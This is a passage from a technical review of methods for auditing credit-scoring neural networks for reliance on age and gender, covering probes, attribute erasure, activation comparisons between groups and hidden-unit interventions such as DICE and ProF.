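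| Dataset | Same applicant, two networks | Two applicants, same network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 |

These results don't transfer directly to FCP or conductance, because Black and colleagues tested neither method. Conductance might be more stable than a gradient at one point, since it averages gradients along a path. Anyone who relies on gradients should still be concerned, because Black and colleagues proved that two networks can make the same decision about every applicant and have completely unrelated gradients, except close to the line between approval and refusal.

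Correlated features are one reason that explanations change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, no feature ranking can have all three of these properties: being faithful to each model, staying the same after retraining, and always placing one of the two features above the other. A faithful ranking that never reports a tie must put the first feature higher for one model and the second higher for the other, so it has to change between them.

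Caraker and colleagues apply this to an audit that compares a proxy for a protected attribute with a legitimate feature. If the two are strongly correlated and about equally important, the proxy ranks higher in half of all training runs, so two auditors who each train their own model will disagree half the time.

That description fits a claim about the lender's training process, but it is misleading for an audit of one model. If a network relies on time in employment and a retrained version relies on age, auditors of the two models can reach different conclusions and both be right. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP can be correct for each model. Their result is a strong reason to repeat the audit after every retraining, but only weak grounds for rejecting the audit of a model already in use.

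It is also unclear how similar the two features have to be for their ranking to reverse. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, one of Caraker and colleagues' tables shows the ranking reversing 48% of the time, and another shows no reversals.

SHAP scores can also change from run to run, because SHAP usually estimates them from a random sample of other applicants. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from the German Credit data, in which two runs on the same network and the same refused applicant had no top-three feature in common. In the same kind of network, the leading feature kept first place in about 96% to 97% of runs on the German Credit data and a small diabetes dataset, compared with 70% on a much larger credit dataset.

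Hwang and colleagues also found that, on small datasets including German Credit, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. FCP and conductance involve no random sampling once the auditor has fixed the network, the applicant and, for conductance, the baseline, so rerunning them doesn't change the scores, but retraining the network still can.

Some evidence suggests that averages over many cases are more stable than individual explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) trained image classifiers from several random starting points and calculated correlations between their attributions across a whole dataset. Most of these correlations stayed highly stable, even though attributions for single images can vary between runs.

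A correlation between age and its composition value would not measure how much a credit network relies on age, although it might be just as stable in credit networks. The correlation is 1.000 in a network with a weight of 0.01 on age and 0.988 in one with a weight of 1, so it would barely change if retraining made age a hundred times more important.

Combining several networks can make explanations more stable. When Black and colleagues averaged the scores of groups of networks, the groups' explanations agreed much more closely, and agreement rose with group size. Caraker and colleagues likewise recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. Averaging is a good way to study what a lender's data and training process tend to produce, but it is a poor substitute for examining the deployed network unless the lender uses the whole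 group to make its decisions.

### What the tests are still good for

When age or gender is an input, a flip test is the better way to detect direct use, and the internal scores are more useful for deciding where in the network to look. With 60 hidden units, an auditor might use conductance to pick the five units through which age contributes most, then change those units' values and see which decisions change. Picking a unit by mistake matters less here, because the follow-up test should reveal the error.

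A disagreement between FCP and conductance can also guide the search. In the network that ignores age, FCP attributed half of the output to age, and conductance attributed none. Those figures would give an auditor good reason to look for two units that cancel each other out, or for an unsuitable code or baseline.

Once a flip test has established that age matters, the correlation can serve as a quick check on the direction of its effect. If a lender expects older applicants to score higher, a negative correlation is worth investigating, because either the network has learned something unexpected or other features are changing faster than age.

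A lender can also use the scores to compare two versions of a model on the same applicants, with the same coding and baseline. If age's total conductance rises from 0.01 to 0.20 after retraining, the new version needs a closer look before the lender uses it to make any decisions. To check whether a rise that large is unusual, the lender can train the new version ten or twenty times and see how much the figure varies.

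## Detecting a protected attribute that was not an input

Forward Composition Propagation and conductance both start from the applicant's features. Most lenders leave gender and race out of the inputs, so neither method can trace these attributes, and a flip test cannot change them.

An auditor who already suspects that an input is a proxy for the protected attribute can change that input and check whether the output changes. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) did this with language models that set interest rates for simulated loan applicants. The prompts named the applicant's university as a stand-in for race, and the models still set very different rates when they received only a credit score and a university. When the auditor doesn't know which features act as proxies, it is more useful to use a probe, a small separate model trained to predict the protected attribute from the activations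 of the hidden units.

### How to train a probe

1. Choose applicants whose gender the auditor knows, although the classifier never receives it.
2. Run their applications through the unchanged network and record the activations in one hidden layer. If the layer has 20 units, each applicant becomes a row of 20 numbers.
3. Train a small model on most of the rows to predict gender. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability.
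4. Test the small model on the remaining rows.
5. Compare its score with what guessing would achieve.

If 60% of the applicants are women, a probe that always predicts "woman" is right 60% of the time, so an accuracy of 66% is six points better than guessing. The standard error is about 3.5 points with 200 test applicants, so that difference could be luck, but it falls to about 1.1 points with 2,000, which makes the difference convincing. AUROC avoids the problem of unequal groups because it compares applicants in pairs of one woman and one man. It is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the woman the higher probability of being a woman, and guessing gives 0.5 regardless of the proportion of women.

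Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, proposed this kind of test for loan applications and called the probe an "observer model". In Allen's example, a lender removes gender and race before training its classifier but still has both in the original records, so it can use them as labels for the observer. If the observer performs well, that shows only that the classifier's activations contain the information. It does not establish Allen's conclusion that the classifier "has indeed learned to discriminate by proxy".

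Allen's chess experiments show how easily an auditor can misread a probe's scores without a baseline. The network had three layers of 128 units and predicted which piece a player would move. A linear probe then predicted from the activations whether White was ahead in material, which was true of 76% of the positions. The probe's accuracy was 77%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, was 0.86. Always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 76% and the same F1 score.

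Two individual neurons also reached 0.86, and Allen took this as evidence that each represents material advantage. An observer with no access to the network could have matched that score. The larger observers did find something, since their accuracy was 81%.

### Reconstructing gender from Taiwanese credit data

Navya and colleagues trained separate "attacker" models to predict gender from clients' other features in the Taiwanese credit-card data, and reported an AUROC of 0.65. This is not a probe result, because the attackers did not use hidden activations. The credit models were logistic regression, which has no hidden units, and XGBoost, which combines decision trees.

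They tested 12 set-ups on 30,000 client records, combining the two kinds of model with three ways of correcting for the small number of defaults and two sets of features. The score of 0.65 was the highest. Gender was easier to predict when the features included age and marital status, and age was the strongest predictor. Among the financial features, the most recent bill and the credit limit carried the most information about gender.

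The result is good evidence that traces of gender remain in the data after gender is deleted, but it isn't evidence about any particular credit model, because the attackers would score 0.65 even if the lender approved everyone. All 12 set-ups also passed the usual output tests, with approval ratios close to 1 and small gaps in error rates. Navya and colleagues take this as a sign that those tests miss hidden bias, but a model that ignored the traces would also pass.

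The other evidence is that SHAP scores differ between men and women, most of all for age. A logistic regression trained without gender multiplies age by the same weight for everyone, so differences in its SHAP scores come from differences in the clients' data. They don't show that the model applies different rules to men and women.

### Low importance scores and implicit bias

*Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* starts from a case where the protected attribute is an input but seems unimportant. A random forest trained on the German Credit data had an average SHAP score of 0.013 for age and 0.015 for gender, compared with 0.093 for the state of the applicant's checking account. The paper argues that such low scores don't rule out bias, because other features, such as length of employment, carry some of the same information. This argument is sound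 and applies even more strongly when the lender has deleted the attribute, because a deleted attribute gets no score however closely the other features track it.

The paper's own measure of implicit bias is less convincing. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network with one node for each feature, in which the connection between two nodes is the strength of their association in the data. Each node starts with the feature's SHAP score for one applicant. The map then updates all the values repeatedly:

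new values = φ × f(current values × associations) + (1 − φ) × starting values

Here f rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1, and φ sets how much the associations matter. The paper treats a high final value for a protected feature as implicit bias. For one applicant whom the forest correctly rated a bad risk, age started at zero and ended with a moderate value.

This depends little on the classifier, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model uses only savings, with a SHAP score of 0.1, and ignores age. The association between savings and age is 0.10, as in the German data, and φ is 0.8, one of the paper's settings. If each feature's association with itself counts as 1, the map settles at about 0.63 for savings and 0.52 for age. Age gets more than four-fifths of the score of savings, although the two are barely related.

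The method also ranked age above gender for this applicant, while two earlier methods from some of the same researchers found more gender bias than age bias. According to the paper, a dishonest lender could choose whichever method gives the more convenient answer.

### Comparing the activations with the raw inputs

A network calculates its activations from the inputs, so the activations can't contain information about gender that the inputs lack. If the inputs reveal gender, even a network with random weights will usually pass some of that information on. An auditor who trains a probe to predict gender from the activations should therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw inputs and compare the two scores.

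Suppose a credit network were trained on the Taiwanese data, and a probe could predict gender from its hidden activations with an AUROC of 0.65. That would be no better than the attackers did with the inputs. A score of 0.55 would suggest that the network had discarded some of the information about gender, or at least made it harder to extract.

Allen's chess network is an example of the second outcome. The board input uses 1 for a white piece and −1 for a black one, with a separate layer for each type of piece. A weighted sum of the inputs therefore gives the material balance exactly. A linear probe on the board could be right every time, but the linear probe on the activations was right 77% of the time.

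A linear probe can predict gender better from the activations than from the raw inputs even if the network has added no information about gender. Suppose every woman in the data has exactly one of two binary features, x1 and x2, every man has both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Logistic regression on the two features gives everyone a probability of one half. But if a network has the hidden units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), their sum is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so a linear probe on the activations predicts gender perfectly. The network has put the information into a form that later layers can use easily. To check whether this explains a higher score, the auditor can also train a more flexible probe on the raw inputs.

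Free text has no table of inputs to probe. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) instead used nine pre-trained language models to compare gender leakage from original biographies with leakage from versions without explicit signs of gender.

### Control tasks with random labels

A flexible probe can score well by memorising cases or by computing the answer from whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from its own capacity. They used probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not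 have learned these labels, so a probe had to memorise them.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but far better at learning random labels. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). An auditor should therefore start with a linear probe and be suspicious of any improvement from a larger one.

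A lender can't copy the control task directly, because each applicant appears only once. In the original task, words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's label in training and use it again in the test. If the auditor labelled each applicant by coin toss, even the most powerful probe would be right about half the time on unseen applicants, so the control would look reassuring whatever the probe's capacity. It would be better to toss a coin for each combination of, say, housing, job type and loan purpose, and give everyone with that combination the same label.

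Later work has questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the ideal model for a control task would only memorise, so the control task is a poor match for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

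*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations, instead of by its accuracy. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did.

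### Erasing the attribute from the activations

A selective probe may predict the attribute more accurately from the hidden units than a model can from the raw inputs, but this doesn't show that the later layers use that information. To test whether they do, an auditor can remove the attribute from the activations, run the remaining layers and count the decisions that change.

For example, the two units in the earlier network with an age input hold risk + age and risk − age. For an applicant with a risk of 0.6 and an age of 0.2, the activations are 0.8 and 0.4. Age is half the difference between them, so replacing both with their average, 0.6, removes it. An output that adds the units stays at 1.2, which correctly shows that it does not depend on age. An output that uses only the first unit falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which shows that it does. Swapping one unit at a time, instead of erasing the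 combination, would have wrongly suggested that the sum depends on age.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to BERT's word predictions. Their erasure method trains a linear probe, removes the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Removing any direction can damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the right word.

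| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

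The last row matters most to an auditor because a probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers, so an auditor should repeat the test on each hidden layer. They also report that probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasing a property. This is weak evidence by itself because they tested only six properties, but the phrase result is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

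The comparison with random removals is just as important. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information required removing 585 directions, and removing that many at random cut accuracy to 56.5%. Much of the damage was therefore unrelated to parts of speech. A credit network with 20 units in a layer has far fewer directions, so removing even a few at random could reduce its accuracy.

Repeated erasure also tends to remove information correlated with the protected attribute. Suppose older applicants are usually lower risks in the two-unit example. After the auditor erases age, the remaining average still predicts age because it tracks risk, so the method removes the average too. The network can then no longer distinguish applicants at all, although its output never depended on age itself.

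More precise methods reduce this damage. When there are two groups, mean projection removes only the direction that joins their average activations. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from beating a constant guess. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared both with the older method on three tasks. In two of them, removing random directions did more harm than the older method's erasure, so the older method gave no evidence that the networks used the erased property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE. The networks also recovered better with these two methods when the researchers restored the property, a sign that the erasure had removed little else.

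Suppose erasing gender from one layer changes 60 decisions out of 1,000. If erasing a random direction changes 55 on average, the result is little evidence that the network relies on gender. If erasing a random direction changes only five, the network probably relies on information correlated with gender. That information may be savings or income, so the auditor still has to identify it and decide whether its use is acceptable, as with any proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it.

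Finding no change is also inconclusive, because all of these methods remove only linear traces, as the subtraction did in the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) pushes a language model's activations towards one gender or the other, rather than detecting gender in them, while the prompt leaves gender unstated. One of its tasks uses the corrected German Credit data, which suits this design because the applicants' sex isn't reliably recorded.

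### Comparing activations between groups

An auditor can also skip the probe and compare each unit's activations between groups. A common choice is the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every woman with every man and counts how often the woman has the higher activation. Dividing that count by the number of pairs gives an AUROC. If the woman has the higher activation in 65% of pairs, the unit by itself is a probe with an AUROC of 0.65. The test therefore has the same limitation as a probe, and it also misses information that is spread across several units.

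Researchers have tested group comparisons most thoroughly on images. Serna, Peña and colleagues (*InsideBias*, 2020) trained networks to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Some training sets were 90% one ethnic group and 5% each of two others, while the balanced sets had equal thirds. For each group, they averaged each filter's activation in the last convolutional layer and took the highest average. They divided the lowest group's figure by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means all groups activate the layer equally.

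| Network design | Trained on unbalanced data | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.99 |

These ratios came from only 15 photographs, and every network had classified all 15 correctly with almost complete confidence. An output test on the same photographs would have found nothing. But there were only eight networks, and an unbalanced ResNet (0.90) scored almost the same as the balanced VGG (0.93). Before choosing a cutoff, an auditor would need examples of networks with the same architecture that are known to be biased.

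Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to detect bias from the weights alone. They used tens of thousands of networks with known bias. For networks that recognised coloured digits, the detector distinguished strong bias from weak with more than 99% accuracy. For face networks, it identified the favoured ethnic group 83% of the time.

The largest test so far is Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026), in *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, which covers more than 127,000 networks for faces and coloured digits. It compares three detectors:

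- **SpaceBias** looks at the last representation before the decision. It describes that representation with what the paper calls neighbour-probability distributions, and uses a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether these differ between groups.
- **ActivationBias** extends the activation ratio of 2020 with a Mann–Whitney test, on the basis that underrepresented groups produce weaker activations in the final convolutional layers.
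- **WeightBias** extends the detector of 2021, which reads only the weights.

As the training data approached balance, the differences between groups shrank smoothly and the detectors became less successful. In one set of digit results, Serna and colleagues detected every network trained with 80% or more of one colour and 86% of those trained with 60%. They cleared 95% of the balanced networks. Even with this accuracy, false alarms would matter in practice. If 100 of 1,000 audited networks had the 60% imbalance and the rest were balanced, the detector would flag 86 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900, so about a third of its alarms would be false.

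"Bias" in these experiments means unbalanced training data. A lender's data can contain equal numbers of men and women and still record good loans to women as bad, and a detector trained to recognise imbalance might miss this. Activations can also differ between groups for ordinary reasons. For example, a unit that responds only to loan size will activate more for men if men ask for larger loans. WeightBias might adapt best, because small credit networks take little compute to train and a lender could train thousands with different kinds of planted bias.

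Comparing applicants who differ only in the protected attribute would remove those ordinary differences. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) does this for language models by scoring each neuron on how its activation differs between paired prompts. A credit classifier that never receives gender would give identical activations for both members of such a pair, so the auditor has to match men and women on features such as income and loan size instead. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) starts with neurons already identified as candidates for a particular racial group and checks whether they respond more strongly to text about that group than to text about others. This comparison doesn't show whether the neurons influence the output, so a second step changes their activations and checks whether the output changes.

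If the auditor only wants to measure a disparity, examining hidden activations may not be worth the effort. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained a different kind of probe to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers. The probe's accuracy depended more on its size and the number of queries than on access to the hidden layers.

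## Changing hidden units to test their effect on decisions

To test whether a unit that tracks age affects the classifier's decisions, an auditor can hold the unit's activation at a fixed value, run the same applicants through the network again, and measure how much less their age affects the result.

Marta's network is small enough to do this by hand. In the earlier flip test, raising her age from 30 to 50 turned a refusal into an approval. Her margin, which is the "good credit" output minus the "bad credit" output, rose by 1.0, from −0.1 to 0.9. The table shows what happens when the auditor freezes a unit at its value for Marta at 30 and then changes her age.

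| Frozen | Margin at 30 | Margin at 50 | Effect of age | Decision at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Approved |
| H1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Approved |
| H2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Approved |
| Both | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | Refused |

H2 accounts for 0.8 of the effect and H1 for 0.2. Correlations could not have shown this difference, because both units change linearly with age between 30 and 50 and so correlate perfectly with it.

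Statisticians call this mediation analysis, and they call the effect that remains while a unit is frozen a controlled direct effect. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to study gender bias in language models.

If either unit is frozen alone, the lender still refuses Marta at 30 and approves her at 50. An auditor who counted only changed decisions would wrongly clear both units, so auditors should record the outputs too.

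### Counting the outcomes one applicant can get

*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduces DICE, a tool that intervenes on hidden units. DICE evaluates each intervention by counting how many clearly different scores an applicant can get when only the protected attributes change.

On the German Credit data, DICE combines two genders with eight age groups to make 16 versions of each applicant. The network scores all 16, and DICE groups the scores into clusters in which no two scores differ by more than 0.025. A single cluster means age and gender make almost no difference to the applicant's score, while 16 clusters is the worst possible result.

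Monjezi and colleagues express the count in bits, as log₂ k for k clusters, so one cluster is 0 bits and 16 clusters are 4 bits. A second version, based on Shannon entropy, also takes account of the clusters' sizes. If n is the number of versions in a cluster, it is

4 − Σ (n/16) × log₂ n

Four clusters of four versions each give 2 bits on both measures. Five clusters of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 versions give 2.3 bits by the simple count but only 1.9 by the second measure, because half of the versions get similar scores.

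This measure is better for ranking cases by severity than an ordinary flip test, which only records whether a decision changes. But it describes scores rather than decisions, so scores of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 form three clusters even if the lender approves everyone above 0.50. It also combines the two attributes, so an applicant could have eight clusters because of age alone.

DICE then searches for invented applicants with as many clusters as possible by repeatedly adjusting features such as savings or loan length. During an hour-long search on the German Credit network, the highest number of clusters rose from 2.3 to 9.6, averaged over ten runs. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of features may be unrealistic and exaggerate the discrimination.

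### Choosing a layer and testing its units

Testing every unit would take too long, so DICE first chooses one layer. For each layer i, it finds δᵢ, the largest distance between the activations of two versions of the same applicant. It then compares this with M, the largest such distance in any earlier layer:

ρᵢ = (δᵢ − M) / (M + 0.0000001)

DICE picks the layer with the highest ρ, where sensitivity to the protected attributes grows fastest. If it followed the formula literally, it would always pick the first hidden layer, because M is zero there and the division gives an enormous number. DICE doesn't pick that layer in any of the ten published results, so the software presumably leaves it out.

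The choice also depends on how the network's weights and constants are scaled. If a lender doubles the weights and constants feeding a ReLU layer and halves the weights leaving it, every decision stays the same, but δ for that layer doubles.

Within the chosen layer, DICE records the values that each unit normally takes, including its minimum, maximum and average. It selects a positive value as "on" and a value near zero as "off", and accepts only values that keep the network's accuracy within five percentage points of the original. It then calculates

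effect of the unit = average clusters with the unit on − average clusters with it off

A positive result suggests switching the unit off, and a negative one suggests holding it on. DICE sets the activation itself, so researchers don't have to ask why the unit was on or off, as they would have to ask why some patients in a medical study took a drug and others didn't.

However, the formula can miss the most important unit. Suppose a network's score depends on age only through one unit. Holding that unit at any constant value, whether "on" or "off", leaves a single cluster, so the formula gives an effect of zero. Comparing the network with that unit held constant to the untouched network, as in Marta's table, would reveal the unit's role.

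### The German Credit results

The German Credit network had layers of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. DICE selected the fifth layer and changed two of its four units, one at a time.

| Change | Accuracy | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 5.05 |
| One unit switched off | 0.992 | 4.62 |
| Another unit forced on | 0.956 | 3.53 |

The number of clusters fell by 9% and 30%. Since nothing else in the network changed, this is good evidence that the two units affect how its scores vary with age and gender.

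This is weaker evidence that either unit carries age or gender. For the unit that DICE forced on, the reported difference between "on" and "off" was only 5%, compared with the 30% drop from the untouched network. Holding the unit at any constant may block some information about age or gender, as in the one-unit example, or the two figures may come from different test cases.

Another possibility is that forcing a unit on pushes all the scores towards one end of the scale. Suppose three versions of an applicant, differing only in age, have margins of −1, 0 and 1, which the output function turns into scores of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. If a forced unit adds 5 to every margin, the scores become 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. The scores now form one cluster instead of three, although age still changes the margin as much as before.

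### Why the accuracy is perfect

The figure of 1.0 is almost certainly accuracy on loans that the network had memorised. Monjezi and colleagues don't mention keeping any loans back for testing, and they trained the network, which has about 4,100 weights and constants, for 1,000 passes over only 600 loans. No model predicts perfectly which borrowers will repay. On these data, Grau and colleagues reported 78.5% accuracy, and Gao, Zhai and colleagues (2022), who set aside a fifth of their records for testing, reported 73.4% in *FAIRNEURON*.

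Other papers in this field report the same figure. The *NeuronFair* researchers list 100% for German Credit among what they call training results.

The interventions describe this network correctly even though it memorised the loans. But a network that memorises may use age to tell borrowers apart, and a network that a lender would actually use might not. The altered network has an accuracy of 0.956, so it gets about 26 of the 600 memorised loans wrong, but it is unknown whether the repair also makes it worse at judging new applicants.

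### A network that failed on age and passed on gender

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested another German Credit network, which had a reported accuracy of 1.0. The test fed the network random applications and estimated how often each group received a given prediction. The network passed if no two groups' rates differed by more than 0.10.

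The network failed for age because the gap was 0.168, and passed for gender because the gap was 0.027. Sun and colleagues used enough random applications to guarantee at least a 90% probability that each gap was accurate to within 0.01.

In Grau and colleagues' network, by contrast, all three attribution methods ranked gender above age. Both results can be right, because the networks and the quantities measured were different. Grau and colleagues averaged the absolute sizes of the scores, so opposite effects did not cancel. They do cancel in a gap between groups, which is how the masked bank could use race and still make equal numbers of offers to both groups.

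The applicants also differed, because Sun and colleagues drew every feature independently. Age was therefore unrelated to savings or job tenure, and the gap could only come from direct use of age. They also took the largest gap between any two of eight age groups, which make 28 pairs, while gender has only one pair. When they merged the ages into two groups and applied a different criterion, the network passed on age as well.

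To find the units responsible, Sun and colleagues sorted each unit's activations into ranges. For each range, they multiplied three quantities: how common it is, how often it leads to the prediction in question, and how much its frequency differs between age groups. The sum of these products is the unit's sensitivity, which isn't a causal effect. For example, suppose a unit has two equally common ranges and each leads to approval half the time. Knowing the unit's range then doesn't help predict the decision, but the unit's sensitivity is still positive if the ranges differ in frequency between age groups.

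To repair the network, Sun and colleagues changed the weights of the ten most sensitive units, some of which were inputs. They searched for better values between zero and twice each original weight. The age gap fell to 0.1125, a real improvement but still above the 0.10 limit, and accuracy fell to 0.945. They did not try the same search on ten randomly chosen units, so the result does not show whether the sensitivity scores helped.

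### Two other definitions of a biased neuron

*NeuronFair* calls a unit biased if its activation changes a lot when only the protected attribute changes. It averages the absolute change over many applicants, picks the layer with the largest changes overall, and flags the units above a cutoff. The average change measures how strongly a unit responds to the attribute, not how it affects the decision. The paper also reports that discrimination fell when such units were set to zero.

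For their main repair, they used the flagged units to generate applicants whose decision changes with the protected attribute, then retrained the network on a tenth of these cases, without editing any units directly. On German Credit, the share of random applications whose decision depended on age fell from 30.9% to 2.3%, and the share that depended on gender fell from 5.2% to 0.5%. Retraining on cases from Aequitas, an older tool that does not use the hidden units, reduced the shares to 3.7% and 0.8%. Using the flagged units therefore added little to the improvement from retraining.

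Gao and colleagues look for paths through the network instead of single units. For each training loan, they trace the prediction backwards through the connections that contributed most to it. They regard a path as biased if few loans use it compared with the most common path. They then retrain the network with dropout, which randomly switches off units, but only for the loans on the rare paths. This is meant to make the network use a wider set of features for those loans.

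The search for rare paths doesn't use the protected attribute, so a path might be rare just because a loan is unusual. Results varied between datasets. On COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.341 to 0.013. On German Credit, the gender gap barely changed, from 0.048 to 0.047, which Gao and colleagues attribute to having only 600 records.

The ratio between the two groups' rates on German Credit rose from 0.41 to 0.83 because the network gave both groups that prediction more often, while the gap between their rates stayed about the same. The initial ratio of 0.41 and gap of 0.048 imply rates of about 3% and 8%, and the later figures imply about 24% and 28%. These rates are approximate because the published figures are averages over ten runs.

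### Whether a single unit is the right thing to test

Age often reaches the decision through many units. *NeuronFair* flagged 24 of the 32 units in the chosen layer of one income network. A very narrow layer creates the opposite problem. The fifth layer of the DICE network compresses everything about an applicant into four numbers, so changing one of them probably alters much more than the use of age.

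Some units can also act as backups for others. Suppose two units, a and b, are each 1 for young applicants and 0 for everyone else, and the next layer calculates a penalty:

penalty = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

A young applicant's penalty is 1. It stays at 1 if the auditor switches off only one of the two units and falls to 0 if both are off, so testing the units one at a time would show no effect.

*Fairness Pruning* switched off the neuron in a language model that responded most strongly to changes in demographic attributes. Two measures of bias moved by only 0.12 and 0.07 percentage points, and five of nine sample texts were unchanged. The paper attributes this to other neurons compensating, but the result would be the same if the neuron had never mattered. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test on groups of neurons. The neuron may also have been suppressing bias, since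 its score didn't indicate the direction of its effect.

In a network with 60 hidden units, an auditor can test all 1,770 pairs, and even the 34,220 groups of three if each test is quick. The auditor can also freeze units cumulatively, starting with the one through which age has the highest conductance, until changing an applicant's age has almost no effect. If three units are enough, the network's use of age is concentrated in a few units. The auditor learns nothing from freezing an entire layer, because that removes the effect of every input.

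The value at which the auditor holds a unit also matters. If the auditor sets H1 to zero for everyone, "bad credit" is always 0 and "good credit" is at least 0.2. The lender then approves every applicant, so age never changes a decision. This is not a complete repair, because H1 carried only a fifth of age's effect on Marta's margin and the network no longer distinguishes good risks from bad.

DICE guards against this with its accuracy limit and by using values that the unit has taken before. But a value that is normal for one unit can be impossible in combination with another unit's value. For example, no application to Marta's lender can produce an H1 of 0.9 together with an H2 of 0.5. It is safer to use the unit's activation for the same applicant at a different age, as in Marta's table. If age isn't an input, the auditor can use the activation for a closely matched applicant of a different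 age.

Borrowing an activation also helps when a unit mixes several features, as one unit in the Titanic network mixed sex with class. Gao and colleagues assume that every neuron mixes features this way. Holding a mixed unit at one value for everyone blocks all of its features, but giving it the activation it has for the same applicant at another age changes only the part that depends on age.

### Repairs that don't single out units

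*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper by a team that includes all four DICE researchers, keeps the cluster count but no longer looks for responsible neurons. Its tool, HyFair, gives two copies of a network the same application with different protected attributes, and a mathematical solver looks for the largest possible difference in output. If that difference is at most 0.05, HyFair certifies the network as fair in this sense. Otherwise, it searches near the example it has found for applicants with more clusters.

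HyFair was tested on 20 networks trained on census income and bank marketing data. In one income network, it found 2,245 discriminatory cases, but on average only about four of them had the maximum of 19 clusters. It then used decision trees to describe the applicants affected. One rule covers people who have capital gains of $11,000 or less, work no more than 64 hours a week and meet several other conditions. Retraining guided by such rules reduced discriminatory cases to about 770. A rule like this is more useful to a lender than a neuron's number because it identifies the people at risk.

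Remi, the successor described in *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), leaves the network's hidden units unchanged. It learns rules that predict which applicants would get a different decision if their protected attributes changed. When a new application matches a rule, the software can correct the decision or send it to a person. This reduced neural networks' discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. An internal audit of the unchanged network would still find its original reliance on protected attributes, and the auditor would have to test the network and its rules together.

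In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) change whole layers of the network. They criticise earlier methods that adjust or isolate individual neurons because these offer no guarantee, even for the pairs of applications used in the repair. Their method, ProF, calculates the range of each unit in the last hidden layer across all possible values of the protected attributes. For Marta, H1 ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 and H2 from 0 to 0.9 across all ages. ProF retrains the network to narrow these ranges, then uses a solver to adjust the output weights until no value of the protected attributes can change the decision.

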